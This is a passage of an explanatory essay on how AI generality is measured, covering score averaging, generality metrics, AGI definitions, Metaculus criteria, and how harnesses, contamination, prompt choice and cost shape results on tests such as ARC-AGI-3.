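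*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to define intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The preference for simplicity also fits poorly with what people want from machines. A program that described city traffic would be extremely long, so driving would add almost nothing to an agent's score, however useful a robotaxi might be.

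### Two profiles with the same average

Even when everyone agrees on the tasks and weights, an average can hide a complete failure. Systems X and Y have the same mean on four equally weighted tasks:

| | Scores | Mean | Geometric mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 90, 90, 90, 0 | 67.5 | 0 | 0 |
| System Y | 68, 68, 68, 66 | 67.5 | 67.5 | 66 |

The geometric mean of four scores is the fourth root of their product. A single zero makes the product zero, so X's geometric mean is 0. Y's is 67.49, almost the same as its ordinary mean, because its scores are nearly equal.

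The right figure depends on how people will use the system. Suppose the scores are percentage chances of success. If users bring one task at a time and all four are equally common, both systems succeed 67.5% of the time, so the ordinary mean is the right summary. If a job requires all four tasks, as an insurance claim might, X never finishes one, while Y finishes about 21% of them (0.68 × 0.68 × 0.68 × 0.66) if its failures are independent. The geometric mean is the better guide here because it comes from the same product, but readers still have to multiply the scores together to see that Y is far from reliable.

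The geometric mean and the minimum both have weaknesses. If X's last score rises from 0 to 1, its ordinary mean rises by a quarter of a point, but its geometric mean jumps from 0 to 29. The geometric mean is therefore not very informative unless testers measure very low scores with great precision. The minimum depends only on the worst score, so it is the same for X as for a system that scores 0 on all four tasks. Adding tasks can lower the minimum but never raise it, and with enough tasks every system's minimum would probably be 0.

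Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these figures as members of one family:

Mₚ = ((s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + sₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary mean. As p approaches 0 it becomes the geometric mean, and as p falls towards minus infinity it approaches the minimum. The lower p is, the less strengths can make up for weaknesses. Fourati averages the result over all values of p from −1 to 1, which avoids choosing a single value but still requires choosing a range.

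### Success against difficulty

An average also does not show whether a system fails at hard tasks or easy ones. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) defines a fully general system as one that can do every task up to some level of difficulty. By this definition, an assistant that can do all simple tasks and no hard ones is very general, though not very capable.

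They begin with the agent characteristic curve, which plots the share of tasks that a system solves, ψ(h), against their difficulty, h. Capability is the area under the curve:

Ψ = ∫ ψ(h) dh

A second quantity, M = ∫ h·ψ(h) dh, gives more weight to successes on harder tasks. The spread combines the two, and generality is its inverse:

S = √(2M − Ψ²), generality = 1/S

For a given capability, M is smallest when all of a system's successes are on the easiest tasks. Then 2M equals Ψ², the spread is 0 and generality is infinite. The spread grows when a system fails easy tasks but solves harder ones.

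Dhar and colleagues restate the spread with a different formula, in which h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks that the system solves:

S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

They write that this follows the 2021 paper, but the two formulas measure different things. The restated one measures how far the solved tasks lie from their own average difficulty, wherever that average is. Three systems with the same capability of 5 show the difference:

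| System | Spread, 2021 formula | Spread, restated formula |
|---|---|---|
| Solves everything up to difficulty 5 and nothing harder | 0 | 3.2 |
| Solves half the tasks at every difficulty up to 10 | 5.0 | 6.5 |
| Solves nothing up to difficulty 5 and everything from 5 to 10 | 7.1 | 3.2 |

By the 2021 formula, the first system is the most general and the third is the least. The restated formula gives those two the same generality, even though one can do every easy task and the other can do none. Dhar and colleagues intended a small spread to mean success on easy tasks followed by a clean decline, but their formula does not require the successes to be on easy tasks.

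The restated formula also gives lower generality to more capable systems. Take a system that solves everything up to difficulty H and nothing beyond it. The average difficulty of its solved tasks is H/2, so

S² = ∫ (h − H/2)² dh from 0 to H = H³/12

With H = 6, the squared spread is 18 and generality is about 0.24. With H = 12, the squared spread is 144 and generality is about 0.08. The second system can do everything the first can, and tasks twice as hard, with equally regular performance, yet its generality is about a third as high. Dividing by capability to get an ordinary variance doesn't solve the problem, because the result, H²/12, still grows with H.

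The 2021 definition avoids this. For the same curve, Ψ = H and M = H²/2, so S² = 2 × H²/2 − H² = 0 whatever H is. Both systems therefore have infinite generality and differ only in capability. Generality also stays the same if a system's performance starts to decline at a higher difficulty but follows the same pattern. If the decline also stretches over twice the range of difficulty, the spread doubles and generality halves. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues provide a normalised version, from −1 to 1, for comparing results on different scales of difficulty.

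Their results show that capability and generality can differ. They compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles that involve finding the missing letter in a series. Two programs designed around regular progressions of letters were highly capable but less general than most of the people. These programs could solve some hard series of the kind they were built for, but failed on easier series that followed other patterns.

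All of this requires a measure of difficulty. For the letter puzzles, the researchers used a mathematical measure of how much computation it takes to find the pattern. In an experiment on rats' memory for smells, they used the number of smells to remember. But a curve for letter puzzles can show only how general a system is on letter puzzles. Putting driving and translation on one curve would require a scale that could compare the difficulty of driving through a junction with that of translating a paragraph, and Hernández-Orallo and colleagues leave a universal scale for future research. If difficulty for humans were used instead, a machine that solved tasks in a perfectly regular order of its own could appear erratic because of Moravec's paradox.

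### Levels of generality

Other researchers have proposed levels that people can assign by judgement. Morris and colleagues (2024) classify systems by both breadth and performance, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, summarise the scheme. A system is narrow if it does a clearly defined task or set of tasks, and general if it does a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. Each kind can reach five levels of performance above "no AI":

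| Level | Name | Comparison with people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emerging | About as good as an unskilled person |
| 2 | Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3 | Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| 4 | Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile |
| 5 | Superhuman | Better than everyone |

AlphaGo counts as a Virtuoso narrow system, while the general systems of about 2024, such as ChatGPT, reached only the Emerging level. Because performance and generality are rated separately, AlphaGo's superb play doesn't count as progress towards generality.

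For a general system, the Competent level requires median skill on "most" tasks, which can produce odd results. If "most" means more than half, a system at the 50th percentile on 51% of tasks would qualify even if it failed all the others, while a system at the 49th percentile on every task would not. Applying the scheme also requires a list of the tasks to be counted.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate generality separately from autonomy, from the complexity of a system's goals and from its power to affect its surroundings. Their scale of generality has five levels above zero:

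| Level | Range of tasks | Systems they place there |
|---|---|---|
| G.1 | One specific task | AlphaGo |
| G.2 | Closely related tasks | Waymo's cars |
| G.3 | Several domains that need different abilities | ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools |
| G.4 | The majority of human cognitive domains | None |
| G.5 | All human cognitive tasks | None |

The scale makes useful distinctions at the lower end. Waymo's cars rank above AlphaGo because driving combines several related tasks, such as navigation and avoiding obstacles, but below a chatbot that can both translate and give advice. The higher levels each cover a wide range of systems. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools shares a level with the much weaker ChatGPT-3.5, although Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate Claude higher on all three of their other dimensions.

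The required standard also drops from mastery at G.1 and G.2 to successful operation at G.3 and G.4. Because the levels are ranks, the steps between them need not be equal, so averaging the levels would make no sense. They are more useful to a regulator deciding whether rules for one industry are enough to cover a system than to a researcher measuring how fast generality is increasing.

### Ten cognitive domains

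Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, aimed for a percentage. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To decide what that includes, they use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying correlations among many kinds of human ability test. From it they take ten domains, each worth up to 10 points:

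| Domain | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

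Each domain has several parts. Many of the tests look easy for people, such as recalling the gist of a story. The framework includes them because a system can do well on broader tests by working around a basic ability it lacks. Hendrycks and colleagues specify the kinds of task but not a fixed set of questions, so testers can use the best tests available at the time. Two careful testers might therefore give the same model somewhat different scores.

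These scores are old by the standards of the field, and later ones are hard to find. In August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the definition still showed the results for GPT-4 and GPT-5. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) also uses the scores from the original table. The 57% is the score of a 2025 model, not a measure of the current state of AI.

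Equal weights give memory 30% of the total, because three of the ten domains concern it. If those three were merged and the resulting eight domains weighted equally, GPT-5 would score about 65% instead of 57%. The definition also leaves out movement and touch, because Hendrycks and colleagues want to measure the mind rather than the body. A system could reach 100% without being able to drive. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), which draws on the same psychological theory, gives half the weight in its generality score to sensing and moving. A system with 57% on the cognitive half and 0% on the other would score 28.5%.

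In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to equal weighting for another reason. A system that can't retain anything new between sessions loses only 10 points, and Reynolds doubts that such a system could be generally intelligent, however well it did on everything else. Many models compensate by reading long records of earlier work or searching stored notes, which Reynolds regards as imitations of memory. But someone who tests a model with its harness might reasonably count those notes, as an employer would.

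Fourati makes a similar objection and applies the family of means to the same domains. Fourati gives GPT-5's ordinary mean as 58%, one point above the published total. The average over values of p from −1 to 1 is 24% for GPT-5 and 7% for GPT-4. Fourati also reports a geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5, but the zero for memory storage should make it 0%. The 16% comes from replacing zeros with a tiny positive number so the calculation doesn't break down. A number a hundred times smaller would give about 10%, so the 16% provides little information about GPT-5.

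Fourati supports the lower figures by noting that 24% is closer than 58% to GPT-5's scores of 10% to 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract grid puzzles. This is weak support because the percentage of puzzles solved and the percentage of human cognitive ability are on unrelated scales. Fourati's more useful calculation raises the memory storage score from 0% to 30% and leaves the other domains unchanged. Using the published scores, this would raise the ordinary mean from 57% to 60% and the geometric mean from 0% to about 54%, so developers targeting the geometric mean would work on memory first.

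The dispute affects only scores below 100%, because a system with full marks scores 100% under every mean in Fourati's family. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve the term AGI for such a system. No domain can contribute more than 10 points, so extra skill in mathematics can't make up for missing memory. A system with nine perfect domains and no memory storage would score 90% and not qualify as AGI. The objection is that people will read 90% as "nearly there" when the missing tenth could be both essential and the hardest part to build.

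### One number from many benchmarks

A statistical method starts with the scores rather than with someone's view of which abilities matter, as the methods above do. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, so a single number for each model can often reproduce most of a large table of results.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) applies principal component analysis to 19 models' scores on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school and competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. This technique finds the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. That combination accounts for 90% of the variation. The paper rescales it so that the weakest model, Llama 2 70B Chat, scores 0 and the strongest, OpenAI's o1-preview, scores 100. GPT-4 scores 58. These scores are relative to the 19 models, so adding a much stronger model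 would lower GPT-4's score.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, has to compare models that took different tests, since developers rarely run old models on new benchmarks. It relies on a kind of statistical model that psychologists developed for exams, in which a score depends on the gap between ability and difficulty:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a controls how sharply the score rises as C passes D. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together. For example, if a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 50% on a benchmark of difficulty 150, 73% on one of difficulty 140 and 12% on one of difficulty 170. Two models with no benchmark in common can still be compared if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

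Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 of March 2023 a value of 126.2, with an uncertainty range of 120.8 to 130.1. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, has 162.5, with a range of 159.3 to 165.8. The gap between them is much larger than the uncertainty, but GPT-5.5 Pro, at 161.7, is well within Fable 5's range. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, because adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty would leave all the expected scores unchanged. The values therefore don't mean that Fable 5 is 29% more capable than GPT-4.

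Such an index is good for tracking overall progress on the kinds of test it includes. It is a poor measure of breadth, because two models with the same value can have different strengths, and skills that no benchmark covers don't affect the index. It also can't prove that a single ability underlies the scores, because the formula assumes this by giving each model a single C. That assumption has to be tested by checking how well the formula predicts individual scores.

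Even a very good fit would leave other explanations open. Suppose several companies each build a system from two separate networks, one for translation and one for arithmetic, and split the training budget equally between them. Companies with larger budgets will score better on both tasks, so the two scores will be almost perfectly correlated across companies, although the networks have nothing in common. Real models differ in the same way, since newer ones are usually trained with more computing power and better data. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the single score rises with release date.

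Test scores can also correlate because the tests draw on many of the same small skills. If 100 skills vary independently from model to model, and each test draws on 50 of them at random, two tests will share about 25 skills, and their scores will have a correlation of about 0.5 (25/50). If each test draws on 80 skills, two tests will share about 64, and the correlation rises to 0.8. Every test will correlate with every other, and a statistician will find a strong common factor, although no general ability exists in the example. Psychologists argued over these two explanations for correlations in human test scores a century ago. Charles Spearman thought the correlations reflected a general factor, which he called g, while Godfrey Thomson showed that overlapping small abilities could produce them.

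A common factor also describes a group of systems, not any single system. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues point out that a population with a strong common factor can still contain a few extreme specialists. Individuals can also be very general when the common factor is weak. When 496 people solved 23 maze puzzles, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation in their results, yet some of them solved nearly everything up to their own limit of difficulty, which made them very general by the 2021 measure. The choice of population is especially arbitrary with AI systems, because anyone can change the factor by adding a thousand copies of a specialist to the data.

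Experiments that change how one system is trained give more direct evidence of shared ability than correlations across many systems. For instance, Gato's earlier training helped it learn to swing up a pole on a cart but not to play the Atari game Boxing. If one general ability explained all of Gato's skills, the earlier training should have helped with both.

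## Testing whether one system can do many tasks

Measuring breadth requires one system's scores on many tasks, which are hard to obtain. The forecasting site Metaculus set terms for a test of this kind in January 2020, when it opened the question *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). About 1,800 people have made forecasts, and the question was still open on 26 October 2026.

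### Four criteria for a single system

In the original wording, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, an AI counts if it is "a single unified software system" that can do four things:

- Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize. Judges in that contest held typed conversations with people and programs and tried to tell them apart.
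- Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, which are short questions about what a pronoun refers to.
- Reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, using only images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data.
- Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of real-time play.

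*On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that the Turing test is the hardest of these because it is the only adversarial one. The judges are trying to expose the machine, so the difficulty depends on who they are and how long they have. An expert with an hour will catch programs that could fool a casual judge for five minutes. Metaculus did not specify the judges or the time limit, and did not define "reliably". Developers also want models to say that they are AIs, and training a model to do this trains it to fail the test.

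A Winograd schema is a sentence containing a pronoun whose referent changes when one word is replaced. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The test's inventors hoped that nobody could build a successful program using statistics from large collections of text. According to OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1*, statistical methods did far better than the inventors had expected. A system can therefore pass the test without the understanding it was supposed to detect.

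The SAT criterion is hard to verify. Training data drawn from much of the web probably includes many SAT questions with their answers, and even the model's developer may not know how many. Metaculus described all four criteria as easy for a typical college-educated person, although about three quarters of SAT takers score below the 75th percentile.

The word "unified" causes a different problem. Metaculus wanted to exclude a set of specialised programs joined together, like the bundle of driving, chess and translation systems in the first section. It suggested checking that the system could explain its reasoning on an SAT problem, or report its progress and identify objects while playing a video game. But a language model could pass the video game check by watching the screen and describing what a separate Atari program was doing, so somebody would have to look inside the system to find out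 whether it was a bundle.

The clause also allows a lot of preparation. *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would* gives the hypothetical example of training GPT-5 further on SAT problems, Winograd schemas and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system would then be unified, because the same weights would handle every task, and it could explain its answers. But it might be no better than before at a fifth task, or even worse because of the extra training.

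### Three criteria, three models

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school who writes about AI, posted that machines had met three of the four criteria. The table is based on the account of his post in Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026).

| Criterion | Model that Mollick credited |
|---|---|
| Turing test | GPT-4.5 |
| Winograd schemas | GPT-3 |
| SAT mathematics | GPT-4 |
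| *Montezuma's Revenge* | None |

This count combines the achievements of three models released years apart, whereas Metaculus requires one system to do everything. A single newer model might well pass all three tests, but the count does not show that. Blockchain.News also warns that the evidence for each pass varies and that readers should check the original evaluations. Its account gives the SAT requirement as a score of 75%, which is not the same as the 75th percentile, and does not say whether GPT-4 worked from images of the exam.

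Metaculus will accept either a direct demonstration or a confident, credible statement from the developers. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. The official date is then the day someone first publicly described the system, even if the vote comes later.

That rule explains an oddity in the forecasts:

| Date of forecast | Median | Middle half of the forecast |
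|---|---|---|
| 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 9 January 2026 to 5 June 2030 |
| 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 11 November 2026 to March 2032 |
| 26 October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029 |

In Metaculus' October figures, a quarter of the probability falls before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Forecasters in effect gave at least a 25% chance that a qualifying system already existed and that judges would later accept it.

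The median forecast date moved 14 months later between August 2025 and June 2026, while models were improving quickly. It then moved more than nine months earlier by late October, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. These changes don't directly measure progress towards general AI, because a system must meet every condition on a list, and the last one met determines the date. If Mollick's count is right, the forecast depends mostly on an Atari game from the 1980s, on whether anybody sets up a proper attempt, and on how strictly the judges read the terms. A company gains little commercially from exploring those 24 rooms, so a late date could reflect lack of interest.

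Longer lists make the problem worse. A system with an independent 95% chance of passing each of ten conditions has only about a 60% chance of passing them all (0.95¹⁰). Publishing the result for each condition would at least show readers whether a system had failed one condition or nine.

### Pausing the game

In September 2026 a user showed GPT-6 Astra playing *Montezuma's Revenge* with the game paused while the model computed its moves, and doubted that this met the criterion. The criterion doesn't mention pausing. It allows the "equivalent" of less than 100 hours of real-time play, probably because learning programs often run simulated games much faster than a person could play them. That suggests the limit applies to time in the game and excludes the pauses.

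Game time and clock time can differ greatly. If a model pauses the game to think for 20 seconds before every half-second of play, 100 hours in the game take 4,100 hours by the clock, or nearly six months. Pausing also makes the task easier. A person playing *Montezuma's Revenge* has to time each jump while enemies keep moving, but a model that can pause the game only has to plan the jump. A paused game is therefore a fair test of planning, but not of the ability to do tasks in real time, such as driving.

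A better-documented run used *Portal*, a puzzle game in which the player moves through three-dimensional rooms. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes how an enthusiast called CozyBlaze connected Astra to the game through a modified pausing tool. The model received screenshots and information about the character's position, then sent a sequence of key presses. The tool resumed the game long enough to carry them out. Astra finished the game after 3,336 such tool calls, at a list price of $571.

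The full recording lasts about 24 hours and the version without pauses about two, so the game was paused for roughly nine tenths of the time. Both lengths are well under 100 hours. But a similar run of *Montezuma's Revenge* could fail for another reason, because Metaculus allows only visual input and CozyBlaze's tool also supplied the character's position. CozyBlaze said nobody should treat the run as a benchmark.

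### One model, two scores

The harness can change a score even when thinking time doesn't count. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that François Chollet co-founded. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that players get no instructions and have to explore, infer the goal, work out how the game behaves and plan an efficient way to finish. The games avoid language and specialised knowledge.

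A score compares the number of actions a player needs with a human baseline, so a system that finishes every game by wandering around will still score badly. ARC Prize reports that humans can solve 100% of the games, but this describes people as a group. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the gameplay records that the average human tester scored 48%. The first figure counts solvable games and the second measures efficiency, so a comparison between a model and "humans" on this test is unclear unless it specifies which is meant.

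ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for the same model with two harnesses. The "effort" setting controls how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,098 | $17,332 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,317 | $18,147 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,705 | $18,817 |
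| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,090 | $19,285 |

The harnesses differ mainly in memory. With the Standard harness, the model can keep notes throughout the game, but it loses the reasoning behind a move unless it wrote that reasoning down. Suppose it works out that a blue tile opens a door only after a red one. If it writes down only "blue opens door", it may have to rediscover that the red tile comes first. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's reasoning between requests. When the conversation grows long, a feature called compaction condenses it so the model can keep using its earlier work.

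Memory mattered more than effort on this test. With effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter, which gave it better memory, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. That is 34 points above its best score with the Standard harness. On the 167 combinations of game and effort setting that Astra solved with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter runs were about 3.7 times as fast and used 49% fewer tokens, which saved money.

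### Which score is the true one?

OpenAI had argued for preserving reasoning in July, after its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. The model had a record of its recent moves with brief notes, but not the plans behind them. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI argues that a test without preserved reasoning underestimates its models, because it trains them to use their earlier reasoning and runs them that way in its products.

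The argument for a common harness is that a score should not reflect human ingenuity. The Decoder reports a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The people who built the harness had evidently solved part of the familiar game for the model. ARC Prize argues that a truly general system should not need such help with a new task.

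That experiment is strong evidence against harnesses built for a particular game, but weaker evidence against the Provider Adapter, because preserved reasoning and compaction contain no hints about a puzzle and any developer can use them for other work. For a customer who wants to know what the product can do, 99.9% is the relevant figure. The 62.7% figure is better for comparing models from several companies, because it excludes the providers' own memory features, which differ.

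Even a common interface may suit some models better than others. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* describes a dispute partly about whether ARC Prize used an older type of interface that lacked features a rival's interface already had. ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, which is a good solution as long as people repeat the labels, but many did not. The Next Web admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from different harnesses. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement.

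Several other models have since reached similar scores. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7%. The list gave one score per model family and did not label the harness. It showed GPT-6 at 99.95%, far above its best score with the Standard harness, so the other leading scores may also depend on providers' memory features.

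### The claim that Astra is general

According to The Next Web, OpenAI reported in its launch post that Astra scored 99.99% on ARC-AGI-3. At the launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, points out that this is a historical claim. Brockman said it was not unreasonable to think that the era had begun, and that people might later see Astra as its start. He did not say that OpenAI had measured general intelligence and found it. Bauschard calls Astra "proto-AGI".

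ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not be proof of AGI, so it did not change its standard after the result. By its definition, an AGI could learn anything that people can, as efficiently as they do. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of that ability. Its games have a fixed format and a definite end, and the same action always has the same effect. Outside the test, people often have to choose their own goals and deal with events that no rule determines.

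An open-ended game shows one such difference. Vals AI, a company that tests models, ran Astra for 141 hours in *Minecraft*, where players gather materials and build what they like. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* reports that Astra got further than any other AI system had. It then put its most valuable items in a chest, and an exploding monster destroyed the chest and the bed that marked Astra's restarting point. Astra did little but grow potatoes for the next several hours. This behaviour shows only that the model recovered poorly from the loss, although observers called it "defeated". A set of short puzzles can't reveal that weakness, because each puzzle starts afresh.

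Results outside games were also mixed. The Next Web reported that Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its Intelligence Index, the same score as the model Astra replaced. Astra did much better than that model on long knowledge-work tasks and hallucinated less, but did worse on banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long texts.

The ARC-AGI-3 result is still much better evidence of generality than a win at chess. OpenAI's engineers did not know the hidden games in advance, so the model had to do a good deal of the learning itself. Mike Knoop, who co-founded ARC Prize with Chollet, said "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". The result is evidence that the model can learn small, self-contained games efficiently. Many other kinds of tests would be needed to show that it can do the same for all human skills.

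### Choosing tasks fairly

A tester who knows what a system is good at can get almost any result by choosing the tasks. Suppose a system can do 60 of 100 possible tasks. Its developer could choose 20 tasks that it passes, and a critic could choose 20 that it fails. A random draw of 20 would usually include 12 passes, give or take two.

Random selection helps only if the full list is fair. Metaculus wanted criteria that were close to established benchmarks, and researchers build benchmarks where scoring is easy. The Metaculus list therefore has puzzles, an exam and a video game, but no physical task and nothing that takes weeks. ARC Prize has good reasons to avoid testing language and knowledge, but avoiding them leaves out many things people do at work.

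Large collections of commercial games are one remedy, because designers made them to entertain people and AI researchers did not shape them to suit a model. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol has finished *Pokémon FireRed*, *Slay the Spire* and the first stages of the puzzle game *Baba Is You*. This is a varied set for one model, but different people ran the attempts, and the set-ups included a harness built for *Pokémon* and OpenAI's Codex software for *Slay the Spire*. A test of one system would have to use the same harness for every game. Even then, success at 50 games wouldn't show that a system could handle an insurance claim, because games share exact rules, quick feedback and usually a chance to try again.

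### Hiding the tasks

Developers can train on a test deliberately, or by accident because the questions are on the web. To prevent this, ARC Prize keeps some of its tasks private. But testing a commercial model means sending tasks to the company's computers, so ARC Prize requires the company not to retain them. It calls the tasks it sends "semi-private" and accepts that some may leak over time. It replaces the benchmark with a new version about once a year.

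It also compares scores on the public and hidden tasks. If a system does much better on the public ones, it may have learned them, but the two sets can also differ in difficulty. ARC Prize says that the public games of ARC-AGI-3 are harder, so scores on the hidden games should be higher. GPT-5.6 Sol instead scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the hidden ones. It may have been trained on the public games, or the difference may be chance, since ARC Prize uses a single run rather than an average of several.

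Developers can prepare for a test's format even when the exact questions are hidden. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a model with 75 million parameters that was trained only on ARC puzzles. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must infer the rule that connects them. Training and testing took a little over four hours on one processor. The model solved about 76% of the public evaluation puzzles in ARC-AGI-1, a test intended to measure general reasoning, but it was built for grid puzzles and cannot translate a letter or discuss its answer.

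ARC-AGI-2, the next version, uses harder puzzles of the same kind, and it separated the specialist from general models. Cognizant's model solved about 17% of the puzzles, while the GPT-6 family scored 95%, compared with 98.5% on the first version. A tester can therefore learn a lot by changing a task and seeing how far the score falls. A new format would be even more informative, but every format becomes familiar once developers have seen it.

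New products are another source of unfamiliar tasks. OpenAI cites a run by Mollick in which GPT-5.6 Sol beat a randomised daily challenge in *Slay the Spire 2*, a game that came out after the model's training data ended. The training data could not have included guides to the sequel, but it could have included material about the original game. One win also doesn't show how often the model would succeed.

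### Prompts, repeated attempts and cost

A tester who uses a poor prompt may miss an ability the model has, but trying many prompts and reporting only the best score can overstate that ability. Suppose a model has a true success rate of 60% on one kind of question, and a tester tries 20 prompts that make no real difference, each on a fresh set of 100 questions. The best of the 20 scores will be about 69% by chance alone. If the tester reports only that score, the model appears nine percentage points better than it is. The tester can avoid this error by choosing a prompt on practice questions and then using it for the real test.

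Work on the harness can have a larger effect. The Next Web reports that Claude Opus 5 cleared every level of ARC-AGI-3 using a harness built by the chip company Nvidia, after the model had scored 30.2% without it. That result depended on both Opus 5 and Nvidia's engineers. A rule against changing the harness between tasks would stop engineers from writing a separate aid for each task, but they could still build all the aids into one harness in advance. Testing on kinds of task the engineers haven't seen would prevent this.

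Companies can also change scores after publishing them. The Next Web, citing an investigation by *Fortune*, reports that OpenAI altered five figures in its launch post for Astra after publishing it. The stated hallucination rate went from 4.2% to 2% and back. OpenAI said that most evaluations vary by a few points depending on the model version, harness and run. This is a good reason for companies to publish the range of scores from several runs and to explain any correction.

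Cost limits how much anyone can test. ARC Prize's policy allows no more than $10,000 for one run on the semi-private tasks, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says it shows only systems below that amount. Yet every Astra run in the table above cost more than $17,000. Strictly enforcing the limit would have kept a very capable system off the list, but without a limit, a company could buy a higher score with thousands of attempts. Showing the score at several levels of spending is more useful, partly because people may not be able to afford the highest-scoring model. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 59 on the current Artificial Analysis index and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 scores 32, but Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reports that Gemini costs about 13 times as much per task as DeepSeek.

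Comparing an AI system's costs with a person's is harder. ARC Prize estimates that the energy a tester's brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost about $0.006 at household electricity prices. But an employer pays wages, and a fair comparison would also include the cost of the person's education and the model's training.

### From a test to a job

A high test score doesn't always predict useful work, because a test can leave out the difficult parts of the work. The OECD gives the example of a speech recognition system that scores within a few percentage points of humans on a test but can't understand speech in arbitrary contexts.

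Tests that resemble office work are closer to what employers need. OSWorld 2.0 measures how well a model operates ordinary computer software. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports that Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes. Astra's near-perfect score on unfamiliar puzzles therefore did not carry over to using a computer. OSWorld does not measure whether colleagues would trust a model's work or how long they would spend checking it, so finding that out requires a workplace trial.

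Publishing a full profile of scores prevents some of these mistakes. Tom's Hardware reports that Gemini 4 Carbon leads the Artificial Analysis index by one point and has the top score on four of its nine tests. Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Code is better at programming, and at least three other models are better at knowledge work. An employer choosing a model for either purpose would choose badly by looking only at the total. A profile makes it easier for a company to advertise its best score and ignore the others, so whoever runs the test should publish all the scores.

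### Terms for a fair test

A tester who wants to know whether one system can do many tasks could use the following terms. The numbers are suggestions.

1. The developer names the exact weights, harness and tools beforehand, and nobody changes them between tasks.
2. An independent group lists tasks that people do at work and at home, including some physical ones if the claim covers them, and draws 40 at random. At least half are new, and no more than four share a format.
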